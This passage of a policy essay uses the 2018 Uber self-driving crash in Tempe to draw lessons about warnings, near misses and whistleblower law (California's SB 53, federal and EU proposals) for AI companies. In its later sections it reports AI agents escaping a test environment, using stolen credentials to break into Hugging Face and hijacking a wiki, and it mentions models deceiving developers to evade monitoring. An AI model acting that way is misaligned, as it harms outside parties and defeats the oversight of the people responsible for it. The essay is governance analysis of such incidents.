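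Polk returned the case to Maricopa County on the grounds that clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest, which was only partly true. Vasquez's obvious defence was to blame Uber, so prosecutors from an office that had worked with the company had reason to play down its share of the fault. There is no evidence that the old relationship influenced them, but sending the case to a third office could have avoided the question.

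### The case against Vasquez

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, punishable by four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

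Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was among the lowest-ranking people involved. In a 48-minute phone call, an Uber technical programme manager had told Tempe's lead detective he feared that she would take too much of the blame. He thought this would hide the larger problem that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road. He said the company was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

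Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone. Some employees were surprised that no leader lost his job over the crash or its aftermath. Meyhofer was still ATG's chief executive in December 2019, when the NTSB (2019) sent him its recommendation.

There is also a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. She knew the rule against phones, and watching the road was her main duty. Tempe police calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been looking. Flavio Beltran, one of the operators ATG fired for taking a photograph while working, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. Hundreds of operators also worked alone under the same pressures, and as far as anyone knows, most of them did not stream television on the job.

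Vasquez's lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber staff messaging program on the work phone on her knee. But she had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. If her lawyers were right, a work tool distracted her and Uber bears somewhat more of the blame, though she was still looking at a phone in a moving car.

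Probation for endangerment seems a fairer outcome for the safety driver than a long prison sentence for homicide. Her guilt did not rule out fault at Uber, but no criminal court examined her superiors' decisions. Prosecutors had video of where she was looking throughout the trip. The closest equivalent for her superiors was Miller's email, which no prosecutor is known to have used.

### The NTSB's recommendations since 2019

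The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators. ATG had voluntarily submitted a self-assessment in November 2018, but NHTSA's policy did not require one or provide for the agency to approve it.

Neither recommendation appears to have become a federal rule. In a later summary, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB found that the reports were still voluntary, that NHTSA did not evaluate them and that they had very limited benefit. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme to evaluate and oversee vehicles with automated driving systems (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). By March 2026 it had proposed several rules on automated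 vehicle technology and finalised one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

A voluntary programme would not meet the NTSB's request even if NHTSA adopted it. The companies that most need outside scrutiny may well decline it, much as Uber refused to get a Californian permit in 2016.

The NTSB asked Arizona to require companies that wanted to test to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts assess the application before granting a permit. Ducey had signed a new order on 1 March 2018, less than two weeks before Miller's email. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement of compliance, but the state had no process for checking it. Companies with an operator in the car did not have to submit anything, so ATG did not. In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of a research institute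 that would also help develop policy, but this did not create a permit system.

It is unclear whether Arizona has since adopted either recommendation. The NTSB also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to adopt the same measures. Some states now require companies to manage the risks of testing, but many do not, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

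The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber on 26 April 2024, about when ATG had expected to finish its safety management system. The closure does not by itself show that anyone completed the system, and by then Uber no longer owned ATG. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019, the month after Polk cleared the company. Uber sold it to the self-driving start-up Aurora in December 2020, for $4 billion according to CarAdvice's *Uber autonomous car ‘driver’ pleads guilty to fatal crash in the US*. Uber now relies on partners such as Waymo for the robotaxis it offers through its app.

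## What the case can teach about governing AI companies

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the Tempe crash a "painful example" of what can happen when a machine's designers and operators have different ideas of how it works, a problem engineers had long studied in aircraft autopilots. Vasquez, for instance, believed an automatic braking system was running when Uber had disabled it, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, and the paper mainly argues for better ways to share responsibility for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

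*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes the point closest to Miller's. It blames neglect more than any missing technical feature, because ATG had the means to oversee its operators and rarely used them. It overstates the role of ATG's safety culture by calling it the official cause, which the NTSB said was Vasquez's inattention. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, regret that Uber settled with Herzberg's family, because a trial could have tested who is liable when a safety-critical AI system hurts someone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) compares the Tempe crash with a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. It concludes from Cruise's conduct afterwards that companies also need sound procedures for handling incidents.

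These writers start from the crash, but Miller's email suggests further lessons about who answers a warning, what a company does with near misses, and who judges the risk. These lessons are inferences from a single case, so they are worth testing against current law and a recent dispute at an AI company.

### A warning needs an owner

Seven people received Miller's email, and as far as anyone knows, none of them had a specific duty to answer it, so each could assume that another would. Miller's manager reportedly promised a review, but such a promise does little to protect people on the street if the person making it cannot ground the cars. A company could avoid this by naming one person who must reply to a safety warning within a day or two and who can stop the work while investigating the warning.

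California has put part of this idea into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its whistleblower chapter took effect on 1 January 2026 (Public.Law, *Labor Code Section 1107.2*). The act bans retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. The table shows how the conditions for protection (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) would apply to Miller and to a manager who sends a similar email at a large AI company today.

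| Condition | Miller at Uber | A manager at a large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The employer has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations | No; ATG's software only drove | Yes, if its models are large enough |
| The writer is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents" | Doubtful; he worked on trucks and warned about cars | Depends on the job |
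| The recipient is the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the writer, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Yes for ATG's head; less clear for the lawyers | The same |
| The writer has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | No; the cars endangered a few people at a time | Only for certain extreme dangers |

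The last condition is the hardest to meet. A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

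Suppose the manager writes that AI agents keep escaping their test environment, that the staff watching them lack training, and that nobody reviews the escapes. The escapes are the kind of event the act covers, but she would still need reasonable cause to believe that one could do damage on that scale. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, warns that a threshold this hard to calculate may discourage people from reporting. LawAI also thinks the act's wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few specialists. The act does not protect contractors, who often do safety testing for these companies.

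She might do better to report that her company broke its own safety commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a superior or to the government. If the company's framework said that a trained team reviewed every escape, her email would describe a violation, and she would not need to predict 50 deaths. But her protection would depend on what her employer chose to promise, and a vague framework would leave her with less to report.

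Even full whistleblower protection would have done little for Miller, because nobody is known to have retaliated against him. He needed a response to his warning, and SB 53's internal process comes closer to providing one. A large developer must give monthly updates to the person who reported a danger and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. But Herzberg died five days after Miller's warning, before a monthly update would have been due. The act does not require anyone to decide within a set time whether work should continue, and LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

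SB 53 helps an employee who suffers retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Luskin (2025) also credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue a company must exceed to count as large. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

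### Federal and European law

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of potential deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal so far. Miller's claims about damaged cars and near misses would very probably have met the bill's standard, whether or not the act would have covered his employer.

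In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the full Senate had not. It is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

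Federal law could also weaken California's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That would probably include much of SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same draft and note that it has its own whistleblower protections, so employees might get federal protections in place of California's.

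In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which SB 53 does not, and LawAI thinks this matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But an EU employee in Miller's position would still have to connect his warning to a breach of the act.

### Near misses need investigation

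SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the events that count involve harm that has already happened, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act therefore doesn't require developers to report most events of the kind Miller called near misses.

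AI companies have now had many such incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No injuries were reported, so the break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one case its agents hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers did.

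Miller wanted ATG to review every incident immediately, but it could not have done so with hundreds of near misses a week. An AI company running many agents would have the same problem. It could instead investigate all the most serious events and a random sample of the rest, which would show how often staff had wrongly dismissed an event as minor.

### Judges of risk need independence

Before the crash, ATG's head of operations also did the job of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to AI, lists a "permanent rush culture" and misaligned incentives as hazards. ATG's push to "crush miles" is a good example of both.

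SB 53 does only a little about this. It requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but it does not require the people who assess a model to be independent of those who set its release date. LawAI points out that a company could assign its reporting channel to its own lawyers or to an executive whom a report might accuse. The act does keep such a report out of the quarterly briefings given to the accused executive.

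Companies can also get independent review from outside evaluators. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigate for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. Critics said this gave METR too little time and access. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is also relevant, because outside evaluators depend on the company's staff to tell them what they need to know.

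### The dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard such details, which could help someone attack its systems.

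Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation, and he said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also fear the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

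Both sides seem to agree that the stated reason was how the researchers shared information. They disagree about whether the rules allowed it and whether that was the real motive. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the material, the policy, and whatever OpenAI had told staff they could share with METR. OpenAI has published too little for anyone to accept its account on trust, but that does not prove the researchers right.

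SB 53 probably would not protect the three researchers on the known facts. They were likely covered employees because they worked on safety, and LawAI counted OpenAI as a large developer in January 2026. But METR is a private non-profit, and the act does not protect disclosures to private organisations or to the public. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law that did, and that there probably should not be one. The three would have had a stronger claim to protection if they had taken evidence of a suspected violation to California's attorney general, who issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week that the dismissals became public.

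Bullock has a point about private groups in general, since any organisation can call itself a safety group. His argument is weaker for an evaluator that the company has invited in. A law could protect good-faith answers to such an evaluator while leaving other leaks to company policy. Even without a law, companies could agree in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may share and who settles doubtful cases.

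The OpenAI dispute differs from Miller's case. Miller left for another job, and nobody has reported that Uber pushed him out. His warning stayed inside Uber for nine months, while the OpenAI dispute is about information that allegedly left the company. Miller described a specific danger and asked for specific changes, and a death followed within days. No known accident has followed from whatever the three researchers shared. A ban on retaliation would address the kind of punishment alleged at OpenAI but not the apparent silence at Uber, and SB 53's ban probably doesn't cover even the OpenAI case.

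At the end of October, twenty House Democrats supported the researchers by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Miller's email is famous because Herzberg died five days after he sent it. ATG had more than 1,000 staff, and nobody outside Uber knows how many other warnings they sent or how many of those were about harm that never happened. This one email therefore doesn't show that companies should obey every warning.

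A rough calculation suggests that the crash came five days after Miller's warning largely by chance. At 84,000 miles a week, ATG's cars covered about 60,000 miles in five days. If they kept up that pace after reaching two million miles in late 2017, they had driven about three million by the crash. One death in three million miles implies about a 2 percent chance of a death in any given five days. An estimate from a single death is very imprecise, but if Miller had written in January, the following week would probably have passed without a death, even though he would have been just as right about the second operator.

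A company has to judge a warning by what it can check at the time. Some of Miller's claims were quick to check. A supervisor could have watched some video of lone operators within a day, and ATG could have compared his damage figures with its own records. During these checks, ATG could have run only the cars it could crew with two people. Even stopping all the cars for a full week would have reduced ATG's driving by only about 84,000 miles, less than 3 percent of the total.

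A company that stopped testing after every complaint could lose a lot of time. Stopping for a week each month would take up almost a quarter of its testing time. It would be sensible to stop only for warnings that make specific claims about serious harm, and to resume testing unless checks support those claims. It would also help to record every warning and what the company found. After a few years, managers would know how often warnings like Miller's turn out to be right, which they can't learn by looking back at one email.

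### Risks that are hard to count

Car tests produce collisions that people can count, so Miller could compare test cars with ordinary drivers, as he did in a podcast interview that Streetsblog LA (2019) quoted. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. There is no record of past cases to count, and waiting for one would be absurd given the harm each case could do.

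This seriously limits the analogy, though even Miller's figures for damage and takeovers were hard to compare with anyone else's. The incident in which a test car drove along a sidewalk was enough to justify a stop, without knowing how often such incidents happened.

Before an AI company begins a test, people who aren't responsible for its schedule could list similar events that will stop it, such as an agent reaching a network it was told to avoid or switching off its own monitoring. The list would miss dangers nobody had imagined, and some stops would turn out to be unnecessary. Stopping may also harm an AI company more than it harmed ATG, because withdrawing a released model cuts off its customers. That is a reason to apply the list while the model is still in testing, when a stop mainly causes delay.
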